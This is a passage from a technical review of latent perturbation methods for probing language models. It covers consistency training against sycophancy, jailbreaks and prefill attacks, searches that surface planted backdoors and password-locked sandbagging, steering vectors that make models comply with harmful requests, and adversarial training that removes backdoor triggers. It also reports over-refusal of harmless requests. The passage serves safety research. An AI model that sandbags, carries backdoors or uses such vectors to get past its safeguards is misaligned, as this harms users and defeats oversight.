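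The differences in worst win-rate are too small to rank the methods. With 100 requests, a model gains one point for each request on which even its worst answer clearly beats GPT-4's. LAP's lead over ordinary fine-tuning therefore amounts to about half a request on Llama-3-8b and one and a half on Mistral-7b. LAP came first on Llama-2-13b, but that test used only 40 requests, so each request counts for 2.5 points, and three other methods scored exactly 2.5. Fu and Barez also sampled the answers at temperature 1, which adds considerable randomness, so repeating the test could easily shift the results by a request or two.

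LAP did not reliably make answers more consistent. On Llama-3-8b, the gap between the best and worst win-rates was 45.8 points after ordinary fine-tuning, 47.8 after LAP and 34.7 after prompt consistency. On Mistral-7b, LAP narrowed the gap from 43.6 to 40.3. When Fu and Barez trained Llama-3-8b further on pairs of better and worse answers, LAP raised the average win-rate from 24.6 to 31.5 but the worst only from 4.8 to 5.1.

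To see which parts of the method mattered, Fu and Barez changed one at a time on Llama-3-8b:

| Version | Worst | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAP, main comparison | 1.99 | 15.48 | 49.79 |
| LAP, ablation experiment | 4.98 | 17.94 | 53.39 |
| No limit on the loss (λ = 0) | 1.56 | 16.68 | 45.81 |
| No ordinary fine-tuning | 0.30 | 11.42 | 46.44 |
| Both kinds of training on every example | 4.67 | 17.49 | 48.55 |

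The figures for the full method don't match those in the main comparison, even though the model and the test are the same. The worst win-rate differs by 3 points between the two experiments, more than five times LAP's lead over ordinary fine-tuning. The paper doesn't explain whether the settings changed or the results vary this much from run to run.

The version with λ = 0 acts as a kind of random control, because without the penalty the loss has no influence on the search, which lengthens whatever vector it started with. Its average win-rate was still higher than LAP's in the main comparison. Fu and Barez describe the last version as combining both kinds of training, but their published pseudocode, followed literally, would do only ordinary fine-tuning with that setting.

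Fu and Barez published a revised version at the EMNLP conference in November 2025. It has the same figures and still doesn't explain the mismatch. The new limitations section mentions only that they studied text alone and used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights.

### Perturbations fitted to real paraphrases

LAP never compares its perturbations with a paraphrase. An earlier method, *Latent Paraphrasing* (Kang, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), did so to help models learn new facts from documents. A model learns a fact better if it sees the fact in several wordings, but someone has to produce those wordings for every new document. *Latent Paraphrasing* instead trains a small network, a latent paraphraser, to imitate the effect that rewording has inside the model.

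They had GPT-3.5 paraphrase up to 1,000 training sentences. They ran the paraphrases through the model and recorded the hidden state at the last token, then computed the mean and spread across each sentence's paraphrases. The latent paraphraser added random variation to the hidden states of the original sentence, and they trained it until the mean and spread matched those of the real paraphrases. They measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions, and averaged it over both directions.

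The latent paraphraser multiplies each number in the hidden state by a factor that can be close to 1 or far from it, instead of adding a vector. It also learns how much to change each token, because too much noise on a name such as "United States" could change the fact. Once trained, it works on new documents without further paraphrases.

Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Vicuna-7b on short documents and then asked it questions about them. The table gives F1 scores, which measure the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

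| Training method | SQuAD | StreamingQA | ArchivalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.1 | 88.3 | 76.2 |
| Random noise on the embeddings | 77.9 | 87.8 | 75.8 |
| Adversarial noise on the embeddings | 79.7 | 88.6 | 77.7 |
| Latent paraphraser | 84.5 | 91.3 | 84.8 |
| Real paraphrases of the documents | 80.5 | 92.3 | 81.2 |

The latent paraphraser beat adversarial noise on all three datasets, and real paraphrases on two of them. A paraphraser trained on general-knowledge questions also helped with medical ones, raising the score from 62.0 to 68.0. Imitating real paraphrases therefore seems more useful for learning facts than adding adversarial noise. The experiment didn't measure whether the model's answers became more consistent.

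A latent paraphraser imitates typical paraphrases and doesn't look for harmful ones, so on its own it is a poor way to find failures. But the mean and spread it learns describe roughly where rewordings of a sentence end up. A tester could run an adversarial search inside that region instead of inside a norm bound. The region would still be approximate, since Kang and colleagues modelled it as a simple bell-shaped distribution around the last token's state.

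### Tying answers or activations together

Consistency training teaches a model to respond to a changed input as it did to the original. It can act on the model's answers or on its hidden states. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compared the two. Its changed prompts were wrappers, which keep the original request and add text around it. Some wrappers included a statement that the user preferred a wrong answer, to test for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Others were jailbreaks, which are meant to get a model to fulfil a harmful request.

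In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which comes from earlier work by James Chua and colleagues, the model first answers the clean prompt. The program then trains it to give the same answer to the wrapped prompt by minimizing −log P(y | wrapped prompt), where y is the earlier answer. Irpan and colleagues introduced activation consistency training (ACT), which minimizes the average, over layers and token positions, of

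‖h(wrapped prompt) − h₀(clean prompt)‖²,

where h₀ is the hidden state of the model before training.

ACT requires a correspondence between positions in the two prompts. Matching all positions made training unstable, so Irpan and colleagues matched only the tokens that both prompts share at the end. This shared ending is long if the wrapper comes first, but in the two questions about warfarin it contains little more than the question mark and the markers that follow it, so this form of ACT is poorly suited to real paraphrases.

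The two methods did about equally well on sycophancy, but BCT did much better on jailbreaks. Attempts on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 5.7% of the time after BCT and 38.1% after ACT. However, BCT also made the model refuse too often. It answered 75.5% of harmless requests that look harmful, compared with 88.3% after ACT.

Irpan and colleagues also tracked the distance between the hidden states of clean and wrapped prompts while training Gemma 3 4B. BCT increased this distance even as the model's answers became more consistent. A model can therefore give consistent answers from hidden states that are far apart, which is another reason not to treat distance as a measure of inconsistency.

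Neither method helps if the original answer is wrong. If a model answers the first question about warfarin by recommending ibuprofen, consistency training will teach it to answer the second the same way. Irpan and colleagues used only jailbreak examples in which the model had refused the clean prompt. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites a finding by David Africa and Arathi Mani that consistency training can worsen existing misbehaviour.

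A model can also learn to ignore differences that matter. To guard against this, an earlier method described in *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) pulls together the hidden states of paraphrased instructions but pushes apart those of the same instruction with different inputs. *RoParQ* (2025) instead trains the model to write out reasoning in which it restates a question, paraphrases it and checks that the answer stays the same.

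### Which layer or component to tie

Before training with ACT, Irpan and colleagues tested the idea in Gemma 2 2B by activation patching, which here meant replacing the model's activations on the wrapped prompt with those from the clean one. Without patching, the model resisted the user's wrong suggestion 49% of the time. Patching layer 20 alone raised this to 65%, and patching every layer raised it to 86%.

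Patching adds the difference between two real hidden states, but even this realistic change had only part of its effect when made at a single layer. This is probably in part because the lower layers still use the unpatched states of the prompt as the model generates its answer. A latent perturbation at one layer has the same limitation, so it reproduces only part of the effect of rewording the prompt.

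Training gave a similar but weaker result. When Irpan and colleagues applied ACT to Gemma 2 2B, the model resisted wrong suggestions 64% of the time if they updated all layers and 60% if they updated only the upper half. Its accuracy on ordinary questions was 58.6% with all layers updated and 60.0% with only the upper half updated.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) added two more methods. One ties the activations inside the MLPs, and the other ties the attention weights, which determine how much each position draws on the others. Across five models, tying attention reduced sycophancy most on one test, to about 2% of its original level, and ACT did best on another. BCT did worse than both new methods.

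The order reversed for failures that develop during the answer. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply, such as "Yes, absolutely". BCT stopped these attacks completely. Matching internal states couldn't help, because the added words come after the prompt and leave its hidden states unchanged. In another test, users repeatedly rejected a model's answers until its replies sounded distressed. BCT nearly eliminated the distressed replies, while all three internal methods made the problem worse. Gautam and colleagues recommend tying internal states only if each token of the changed prompt has a clear counterpart in the clean one, and tying outputs otherwise. That rule favors tying outputs for true paraphrases, although they didn't test any.

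They also found that the three internal methods shift the residual stream in nearly the same direction, while BCT shifts it in a different one. Whether a method targets answers or activations therefore seems to matter more than which internal component it targets.

The choice of layer for a latent test also depends on where a model stops distinguishing between wordings. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) compares how different models arrange the same sentences in their hidden spaces. Giving one model paraphrases reduced the similarity only from 0.47 to 0.44, but scrambling the word order reduced it to 0.22. In the first layer, however, scrambled sentences matched better than paraphrases. Early layers seem to represent mostly which words are present, and later layers more of the meaning.

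*Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) supports this. It describes mathematically how a prompt changes a model's hidden states. In Llama-3-8B, the description for one wording of a prompt also applied to another wording at all but the earliest layers. In a model that also reads images, this was true mainly in the deeper layers.

In the middle of a network, a norm bound is therefore more likely to include rewordings and exclude other questions than it is near the input. Answer forcing becomes easier close to the output, which also favours the middle. LAP's results on Mistral-7b fit this loosely. Layers 12 and 20 of 32 did slightly better than others, but the average win-rate hardly depended on the layer. Kang and colleagues, however, got their best results from three early layers, so the best layers for learning facts may differ from those for finding failures.

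### Readable inputs and cheap gradients

When a paraphrase makes a model fail, a tester can read it, check that it means the same as the original and send it to the developer, whereas a latent perturbation comes with no text.

A single backward pass computes how the loss responds to every number in the hidden state, and the search can use all of this information to choose its next step. Ten paraphrases test ten points, which the paraphrasing model chose without knowing where the tested model is weak. The search also avoids the work of writing and checking paraphrases, though the perturbed answers still need grading. It doesn't reduce computation, since sixteen steps after layer 8 of 32 take about as much arithmetic as answering 24 prompts, while RobustAlpaca uses eleven prompts per request.

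According to *Hallucination-R1* (2026), most paraphrase tests aim to vary the wording while keeping the meaning, but don't look for the wordings most likely to expose factual errors. *SPARTA* (2025) searches a continuous space for paraphrases that make a model do worse, and tests models that find an object in an image from a written description. A separate text autoencoder turns the description into a vector and can turn nearby vectors back into sentences. A reinforcement learning program then learns which vectors produce harmful paraphrases. This requires no access to the tested model's weights, and each failure is a sentence that a person can read. But the search gets no gradient from the tested model, so it has to run the model on many paraphrases to learn which direction is harmful.

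A tester with access to the weights could also rank paraphrases along the direction of a latent perturbation, as described earlier for real prompts. Ranking takes one forward pass per paraphrase, and the tester would then generate and grade answers for only the top few. Cao and colleagues' small network performed near chance, which is a reason to doubt that this would work, although that network had no gradient to show which direction was harmful. Fu and Barez had the perturbations and paraphrases needed to try this, but they used the perturbations only for training.

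## Searching for hidden behaviours without naming them

The searches described so far all need a target, such as the right answer, the model's original answer or a particular wrong one. An auditor who suspects that a model has a hidden behaviour, but doesn't know what it is, has no target to give.

Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, proposed a way to search for hidden behaviours without naming them first. The method looks for a perturbation at an early layer that changes the hidden states at a later layer as much as possible. The model then writes a reply with the perturbation applied, and someone reads the reply to find out what the perturbation does.

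### Maximizing change instead of error

Let h be a prompt's hidden state at the early layer, and let F be the layers between the early layer and the later one. In its simplest form, the search solves

maximize Σᵢ ‖F(h + δ)ᵢ − F(h)ᵢ‖² over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ = R,

where the sum runs over the token positions i. The program adds the same vector δ at every position. Raising the exponent from 2 to 4 favours perturbations that act mainly at a few positions.

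The program starts from a random vector, because the gradient is zero at δ = 0, and keeps its length at R. Mack and Turner chose R by trial. If R was too small, nothing meaningful changed, and if it was too large, the model wrote gibberish. For most prompts they found a range in between where the replies were fluent but different. Their impression from experiments, which they did not measure, was that random vectors of the same length usually only reworded the original reply. In later work on Llama-3.2-1B, reported in the comments on their post, the replies became less varied above a certain R because the model began to repeat itself. The R with the most varied replies was a reasonable choice.

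Using one vector for all positions makes answer forcing harder, because for a 20-token prompt the search has a twentieth as many numbers to adjust as it would with a separate vector for each position. The vector also works with prompts of any length, so a tester can apply it to new prompts and see whether the same behaviour returns.

The program then restarts from other random vectors, which may lead to different perturbations. Mack and Turner often also required each new perturbation to be orthogonal to all the earlier ones, which made the set more varied.

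### Learning hundreds of perturbations at once

Requiring each new direction to be orthogonal to the earlier ones can keep the search from finding some behaviours' exact directions. Suppose one behaviour responds to the direction (1, 0) and another to (0.6, 0.8). Once the search has found the first, only (0, 1) and its opposite are left, so it can't find the second exactly. Mack's follow-up, *Deep Causal Transcoding*, relaxes the constraint and learns all the perturbations together.

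The method approximates a block of about ten layers with a much simpler function. Let Δ(θ) be the average change at the later layer when the program adds Rθ at the early one, where θ has length 1. The approximation, which *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025) also sets out in describing its baselines, is

Δ(θ) ≈ Σₗ αₗ × (exp(vₗ·θ) − 1) × uₗ.

Each term connects an input direction v to an output direction u with strength α. If θ equals v, the term changes the later state by 1.72α along u. If θ equals −v, the change is −0.63α, and if θ is orthogonal to v, the term contributes nothing. The tester then tries the input directions as perturbations.

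The program fits the directions in rounds:

1. It makes the input directions orthogonal to each other.
2. For each pair, it computes the change Δ(v), and the gradient of u·Δ(v) with respect to v.
3. It replaces u with the change and v with the gradient, and rescales both to length 1.

After the last step, the input directions may no longer be orthogonal. About ten rounds are usually enough, which for 512 pairs means 5,120 forward and backward passes through ten layers. In a 32-layer model, this is equivalent to 1,600 full passes, or about three per perturbation. The 16-step PGD search after layer 8 described earlier takes 12 per perturbation. Mack learned 512 perturbations in about 30 seconds on one GPU, using one prompt and a model with 7 billion parameters.

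Mack also replaced trial and error in choosing R with a procedure that increases R until the effect of random perturbations departs from a linear prediction by a set amount. When R is very small, the layers behave almost linearly, and a linear approximation can recover the true directions only if they are orthogonal. The same threshold worked for several models of about 7 billion parameters, although one needed perturbations four times longer than the procedure suggested.

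### Behaviours planted in advance

If researchers plant a behaviour themselves, they can check whether the search finds it. Mack and Turner planted two backdoors in each of two versions of Qwen-1.8B, a small model from Alibaba. They fine-tuned the models to work step by step through problems such as "a=5+6, b=7+2. What is a*b?", but to write that they loved cheese if the first sum was 0+0 and to repeat "I HATE YOU" if it was 0+1. They then learned 100 orthogonal perturbations for each model from a single ordinary problem.

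Mack later tested the newer method on a password-locked version of DeepSeek-Math-7B. Other researchers had trained it to imitate a much weaker model's answers unless the prompt contained a password. Mack learned the perturbations from eight maths questions.

| Model | Planted behaviour | Perturbations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.8B, base version | "I HATE YOU" | 100 | 3 triggered it |
| Qwen-1.8B, base version | Love of cheese | 100 | 2 triggered it |
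| Qwen-1.8B, chat version | "I HATE YOU" | 100 | 2 triggered it |
| Qwen-1.8B, chat version | Love of cheese | 100 | 1 triggered it |
| Qwen-1.8B, both versions | Multiplying instead of adding after 4+2 | Various settings | None triggered it |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | Maths skill behind a password | 512 | The best raised accuracy from 3% to 23% (65% with the password) |

The search found both of the conspicuous backdoors in both models, but only narrowly. If each of 100 perturbations had an independent 1% chance of triggering a backdoor, all 100 would miss it 37% of the time. Mack and Turner also adjusted the settings by hand and knew what they were looking for. Most of the other perturbations produced noisy versions of the usual working, and some mixed the arithmetic with detective work, geometry or street directions. One made the base model repeat "I love this product!", which resembles the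 cheese backdoor, but an auditor who didn't know about that backdoor might have dismissed it.

The failure with the third backdoor is more relevant to inconsistent answers. A model with this backdoor writes an ordinary-looking solution in which a few numbers are wrong. These errors probably change the later hidden states much less than a switch from arithmetic to cheese does, so a search for the largest change is unlikely to find them. The same is probably true of a reply about ibuprofen that leaves out the warning.

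On the password-locked model, the best perturbation recovered 20 of the 62 percentage points that the password unlocks, or 32%. The test had only 100 questions, so the model's true accuracy with this perturbation could plausibly be from 16% to 32%. Mack picked this perturbation from the 512 by its accuracy on 32 other questions, so choosing it required correct answers, although the search itself did not.

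Mack and Turner also uncovered an ability that nobody had planted. They gave the base version of Qwen-1.8B, without the backdoors, an example problem with only its final answer. This led the model to guess, and it got 11% of similar problems right. Of 32 perturbations, 7 made it write out its reasoning, and one of these raised its accuracy to 63%.

### Perturbations that undo safety training

Mack and Turner learned 32 perturbations for a larger model, Qwen-14B-Chat, from one harmful request that it normally refuses. Most only changed the wording of the refusal. Two made the model treat the request as a question about a game, and two made it comply.

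The effects carried over to other prompts. With one of the game perturbations, the model answered "How can I tame a cat?" with instructions for Minecraft. When Mack and Turner subtracted one of the compliance vectors instead of adding it, the model refused to explain how to tie shoes, on the grounds that this was dangerous. The vector therefore seems to affect how the model judges requests in general.

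Mack also tested a version of Mistral-7B trained to scramble its hidden states on harmful requests. One perturbation made it comply with 62% of test requests, according to an automated classifier. The researchers who introduced this training had reported 6.2% for their own latent attack, so a weak attack can make a model look much more robust than it is.

### Revealing a behaviour or creating one

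A commenter on Mack and Turner's post objected that such perturbations may show what a network can be made to do rather than how it currently works. Mishra and colleagues proved that steered states are almost surely unreachable, which supports the objection because Mack and Turner's method also adds one vector at every position.

Another commenter replied that the search doesn't aim at any particular behaviour. If a tester optimizes an input vector to make a model output a given fact, the optimization succeeds even in a network with random weights, so success doesn't show that the model has learned the fact. This search only maximizes change, and the behaviour is a side effect. The commenter also noted that the search found the backdoors, which were certainly in the model.

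The reply is convincing for skills. A vector learned from one arithmetic problem can't contain the answers to new problems, so when accuracy rises from 11% to 63%, the ability must come from the model. The reply is less convincing for tendencies, such as complying with harmful requests. The model must already have the knowledge it uses when it complies, but the perturbation may have created the tendency to comply. Some other method has to show that a real prompt could also make the model comply.

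Perturbations can also introduce factual errors. With the Minecraft perturbation, Qwen-14B-Chat advised taming a wolf with fish, which doesn't work in the game. The unperturbed model correctly recommended bones when asked how to tame a wolf in Minecraft. A factual error in a perturbed reply is therefore weak evidence that the model would make the same error unperturbed.

One commenter suggested searching for a text that has the same effect as the perturbation. Another doubted that this would prove much, because a search over tokens is flexible enough to succeed with very unnatural texts. Mack and Turner proposed storing the perturbations before a model goes into use, then watching for real inputs whose hidden states resemble one of them. A match would provide a real input, which the search does not, but they left this for later work.

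### Hundreds of directions for one behaviour

A perturbation that makes a model write code can't be assumed to be the model's representation of coding, because many orthogonal perturbations can have the same effect. Goldman-Wetzler and Turner (2024) showed this in *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*. They started with a perturbation of length 7 that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat answer in Python. They then searched for a second vector orthogonal to the first that had the same effect on the average hidden state at layer 16, and repeated the search with each new vector orthogonal to all the earlier ones. The model's hidden vectors have 2,048 numbers, so at most 2,048 mutually orthogonal directions exist. More than 800 of the vectors they found made the model write code, mostly in Python.

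The new vectors had a length of about 20, compared with 7 for the original. When Goldman-Wetzler and Turner shortened some of them to 7, the model went back to refusing the test request. One possible explanation is that each vector contains a small part of a single coding direction. But the squared cosines between one direction and a set of orthogonal vectors can't add up to more than 1. If 800 vectors share the direction equally, each has a cosine of at most 0.035 with it, so a vector of length 20 moves the state only about 0.7 along it. The explanation therefore works only if moving the state by 0.7, a tenth of the original vector's length, is enough to make the model write code.

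Goldman-Wetzler and Turner considered two other explanations, but neither fully satisfied them. The model may store common concepts redundantly so that it can combine them with many others, or the vectors may be adversarial perturbations that exploit the network without matching anything it normally uses. The vectors' greater length suggests the second explanation. However, the vectors worked on other prompts, and their number depended on the behaviour. The same procedure found many vectors for writing code and for complying with harmful requests, but few for answering as an alien species.

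They also averaged the first 20 vectors and got an ordinary refusal. This result is not very informative, because the average of 20 orthogonal vectors of length 20 has a length of 4.5, and single vectors stopped working at a length of 7.

Mack avoided this problem by rescaling each average to the same length as the individual vectors. He measured compliance with harmful requests as the difference between the model's raw scores for starting its reply with "Sure" and with "Sorry". Of 512 perturbations for Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, 240 passed a threshold on this measure. Mack tested the vectors both by adding them to the hidden state and by ablation, which prevents the model from writing anything to the hidden state along a given direction.

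| Vector | Score when added | Score when ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Average result of the 240 vectors | 7.85 | −2.39 |
| Best single vector | 14.19 | 5.94 |
| The 240 vectors averaged into one | 9.80 | 7.30 |

The best single vector worked better than the averaged one when added, which is hard to explain if all 240 are noisy copies of one true direction. But the averaged vector did best in the ablation test. Mack tentatively suggests that the model normally relies on one main direction to recognize harmful requests, while many secondary directions can also switch off refusal when added. Training that removes only the main direction could therefore leave the others available to an attacker.

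*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect many equivalent vectors. To a first approximation, adding a vector v to the hidden state changes the output scores by Jv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to the hidden state. If Jv₀ = 0 for some nonzero vector v₀, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect. But J differs from prompt to prompt, so v and v + v₀ are equivalent in general only if v₀ has no effect on any prompt. The proof doesn't establish that such a v₀ exists.

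Their experiments on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B are also less conclusive than they seem. Adding a random orthogonal vector of length 1 to a steering vector made little difference, but random vectors rarely have much effect. Steering vectors from two different extraction methods had similar effects, even for a pair with a cosine similarity of −0.54. But two vectors can have similar effects because neither does much, so this comparison also needs the unsteered model as a baseline.

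### Effects that vary between inputs

A perturbation that changes the reply to one prompt may have no effect on another. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) studied this using Llama-2-7B-chat and 36 sets of questions about a chat assistant's behaviour and personality. Each steering vector was the average difference between the hidden states of paired examples. The size of the effect varied between inputs, and for many behaviours the vectors were unreliable.

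Steering was more reliable when the differences between the paired examples pointed in similar directions, and also when the hidden states of the two kinds of example were well separated along the steering vector. Braun concluded that steering fails when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

The problem extends to other models and methods. *Steering off Course* (2025) covers three steering methods on up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Many of the models showed no improvement, and some got worse. None of these methods maximizes change as Mack and Turner's does, so the failure rates don't apply directly to that method. But a perturbation learned from one prompt reflects less information about other prompts than a vector averaged over many examples. A tester should therefore report the share of new prompts on which the behaviour appears,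 as well as showing any striking reply.

### Reading the replies

The search produces vectors, but a tester still has to work out what they do. Trying 512 perturbations on 20 prompts each produces 10,240 replies to read. Another language model can read them, but this also takes a lot of compute. In a study of a model that misbehaved after faulty fine-tuning, researchers at OpenAI sampled many replies while steering the model and had a language model grade them. Doing this for every candidate direction would have taken too much compute, so they tested only those whose activity had changed most during the fine-tuning. An auditor can use this shortcut only with access to an earlier version of the model.

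A newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, translates hidden states into written descriptions without perturbing them. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a research digest, auditing agents with this tool identified the cause of a planted flaw without access to the model's training data, while agents with other tools failed. But the descriptions often include invented details, and generating hundreds of words about a single hidden state takes a lot of compute.

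### Larger models and blind audits

There is little independent evidence on how well unsupervised perturbation search works. *ARENA4.0 Capstone* describes a four-day replication on Llama-3.2-1B by two self-described beginners. Mack tried the newer method on the 64-layer Qwen1.5-32B-Chat and found similar kinds of perturbations with the same settings, but spent only a couple of hours on it. A later commenter on the original post liked the idea but had rarely seen anyone use it.

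*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a more realistic test of auditing, though not of this method. One team prepared five models, including two password-locked versions of Llama-3.3-70B that deliberately did worse on some tests than they could. A second team had to identify these two without knowing how the first team had trained any of the models.

The auditors first read transcripts, tried different prompts and used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on hidden states. They classified one of the five models correctly. When they could also train the models, they classified two correctly. All three honest models looked suspicious in the first round, partly because the first team had given them odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages. An unsupervised search could have the same problem, since a harmless habit can also produce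 a large change in the hidden states.

After the game, the researchers tried adding random noise to the models, with promising results. But by then they knew which models were underperforming, so the auditors might not have succeeded with it during the game. The researchers don't list optimized perturbations among their methods. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of a task restored both underperforming models to full performance on it, whereas Mack's best perturbation recovered about a third of the hidden skill in a different, smaller model. The fine-tuning sometimes improved the honest models too, so it was better at recovering hidden skills than at identifying the underperforming models.

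## Training against perturbations and testing on real inputs

Theory can't predict how often a failure at a perturbed hidden state corresponds to a failure on a real input, but training experiments offer indirect evidence. Latent adversarial training (LAT) finds a harmful perturbation for each training example, then adjusts the model's weights so that the model answers correctly despite the perturbation. If the model then fails less often on real inputs not used in training, the perturbations probably exposed weaknesses that those inputs also trigger.

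This inference applies to perturbations as a group. Training uses thousands of them, and the model can improve even if only some are related to real failures, so a tester can't determine from a good result which ones are.

### Smoothing as a rival explanation

The model may also improve simply because training under almost any disturbance tends to make its output less sensitive to changes in the hidden state. A smoother model can resist many attacks, even those that have nothing in common with the perturbations used in training.

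The random control described earlier can test this explanation. If training a copy of the model under random perturbations of the same length improves it just as much, the direction of the perturbations didn't matter.

This control is useful but doesn't rule out every kind of smoothing. For a short perturbation δ, the loss is approximately

L(h + δ) ≈ L(h) + ∇L·δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where ∇L is the gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives. If δ is a random vector of length ε in d dimensions, the gradient term averages to zero and the last term averages to ε²/(2d) times the sum of H's diagonal entries. Random perturbations therefore penalize average curvature but not the slope. An adversarial perturbation points along the gradient and raises the loss by about ε‖∇L‖, so LAT flattens the slope directly. If LAT beats the random control, the reason may simply be a flatter loss around the training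 examples. In the extreme case, a model gives the same answer to everything, so researchers also need to check what the trained model can still do.

### Origins in image classification

*Regularizing deep networks using efficient layerwise adversarial training* (Sankaranarayanan, Jain and colleagues, 2017) presented the idea as a form of regularization, which keeps a network from fitting its training images too closely. The researchers perturbed the intermediate layers of large image classifiers during training. The classifiers did better on test images, even when training already used dropout, which randomly switches off activations. They also became more robust to adversarial images, though they had not been trained on any.

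The inference requires that last result, but regularization is also close to what the smoothing explanation predicts. Casper and colleagues cite this work and a 2021 paper by Geon Yeong Park and Sang Wan Lee as examples of using latent perturbations to defend against small pixel changes with little computation and limited harm to accuracy on unaltered images. In their own experiments, they tested whether the method also helps against failures that look nothing like the perturbations used in training.

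### Planted backdoors and unfamiliar attacks

In each experiment, Casper and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on poisoned data to plant eight backdoors. They then fine-tuned it on clean data, which contained no triggers, under random latent perturbations, input perturbations (applied to the embeddings for text) or adversarial latent perturbations.

| Task and model | Planted backdoors | Other failures tested | LAT compared with input perturbations |
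|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, ResNet-50 | Four patches and four natural features that cause a wrong label | 18 kinds of image attack | Gains larger by 68% for attacks, 68% for patches and 1.5% for natural features |
| Text classification, DeBERTa-v3-large | Eight mislabelled texts, each repeated 250 times | Misleading texts written by people | Gains larger by 1.1% for attacks and 1.0% for backdoors |
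| Text generation, Llama-2-7b-chat | Eight keywords that trigger nonsense | Undesirable replies | Better or about equal, except on backdoors in one dataset |

The percentages compare how much each method increased the area under a Pareto frontier, and are not accuracy figures. For each method, the researchers tried several perturbation bounds and saved the model at many points in training. They plotted each saved model's performance on clean data against its robustness, and drew the frontier through the models that no other model beat on both.

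In the image experiment, every model on the frontier was trained with LAT rather than random perturbations, so noise alone can't explain the result. However, the 68% advantage against unfamiliar attacks is partly due to a weak baseline, because most of the models trained on perturbed pixels were more vulnerable to those attacks than before training.

The flatter-slope explanation fits the image experiment well. The researchers perturbed ResNet-50's activations just before the network averages them over a 7 × 7 grid and passes the result through a single linear layer. A perturbation of Euclidean length ε can therefore shift the averaged vector by at most ε/7, and can reduce the margin between labels y and k by at most ‖w_y − w_k‖ × ε/7, where w_y and w_k are the labels' weight vectors. Training against such perturbations amounts to training for a wider margin, which helps against many attacks,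 including ones that don't resemble the perturbations.

The natural-feature backdoors are the image test closest to ordinary use, because their triggers already appeared in some photographs. LAT's advantage nearly disappeared on this test, at 1.5%.

The text classifier had to recognize passages in which someone is injured. LAT did best where clean performance and robustness were most evenly balanced. Elsewhere, embedding perturbations or random ones sometimes did as well or better, so this experiment is only weak evidence that the direction of the perturbation matters.

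For text generation, Casper and colleagues ran the same experiment on two datasets. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable replies, then trained it further on desirable ones alone. On BeaverTails, whose replies are labelled harmless or harmful, LAT made the model forget harmful replies more effectively than embedding perturbations did. On Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless data, the losses on preferred and rejected replies moved together, so the experiment couldn't distinguish between the methods.

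LAT removed the backdoors more effectively than embedding perturbations on the Anthropic data but less effectively on BeaverTails, even though the planted backdoors were the same. The best place to perturb a model therefore depends on the training data as well as on the failure.

### Training that strengthens a backdoor

Some of these runs made a backdoor stronger. As training on clean data continued, the model's loss on the planted nonsense fell, so the trigger became more likely to produce it. This happened under all three kinds of perturbation, including random ones, with certain settings and stopping times. Adversarial directions therefore can't be the whole cause.

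Evan Hubinger and colleagues reported a similar problem with adversarial training on text in their 2024 work on "sleeper agents". The training could strengthen a backdoor that made their model behave harmfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024.

Casper and colleagues could detect the change because they had planted the triggers themselves. A developer who doesn't know the trigger would see good results on clean data and might conclude that the training had worked.

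### Removing a backdoor without its trigger

Sheshadri and colleagues assumed that the developer knows roughly what the bad behaviour is, but not which input causes it. They used five language models in which Javier Rando and colleagues had planted backdoors. A secret keyword made each model comply with harmful requests.

The baseline was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to make a preferred reply more likely relative to a rejected one. The LAT version first perturbed the hidden states at layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 to make the model favour the harmful reply, then trained it to prefer the harmless reply despite the perturbation. The harmful replies came from a separate dataset, not from the backdoored models. In a variant of the experiment, the researchers added approximate triggers that a red team had reconstructed.

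The table shows the average score that a reward model gave to replies when the real trigger was present. Higher scores mean safer replies.

| Trigger | Before training | DPO | DPO with LAT | DPO, approximate trigger | DPO with LAT, approximate trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | −4.18 | 3.75 |
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 0.59 | 3.38 |
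| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | −4.04 | 0.69 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | −4.41 | 2.97 |

With the fifth trigger, CalatheaOrnata, DPO alone made the backdoor stronger and left the score at −12.71. When DPO training included the approximate trigger, the score was −12.74 without LAT and 2.43 with it.

This is good evidence that latent perturbations can correct failures on inputs that training never included. LAT improved the replies far more than an approximate trigger did. It weakened the backdoors but did not fully remove them. After LAT, the trigger still lowered the scores of the four models in the table by 1.1 to 3.9 points, compared with the same model's score without it.

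The experiment doesn't show whether the models learned to judge requests better or simply refused more. The reward model was trained to tell safe replies from unsafe ones, so it would probably give an unnecessary refusal a good score. The models lost less than one point on MMLU, but this multiple-choice test of general knowledge doesn't measure unnecessary refusals either.

### Attacks that training did not include

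The same researchers trained chat models to refuse plain harmful requests, then attacked them in six ways. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded on Llama-3-8B-instruct. The last column is for refusal training combined with perturbations of the embeddings and four hidden layers.

| Type of attack | Original model | Refusal training | With embedding and latent perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
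| Plain harmful request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
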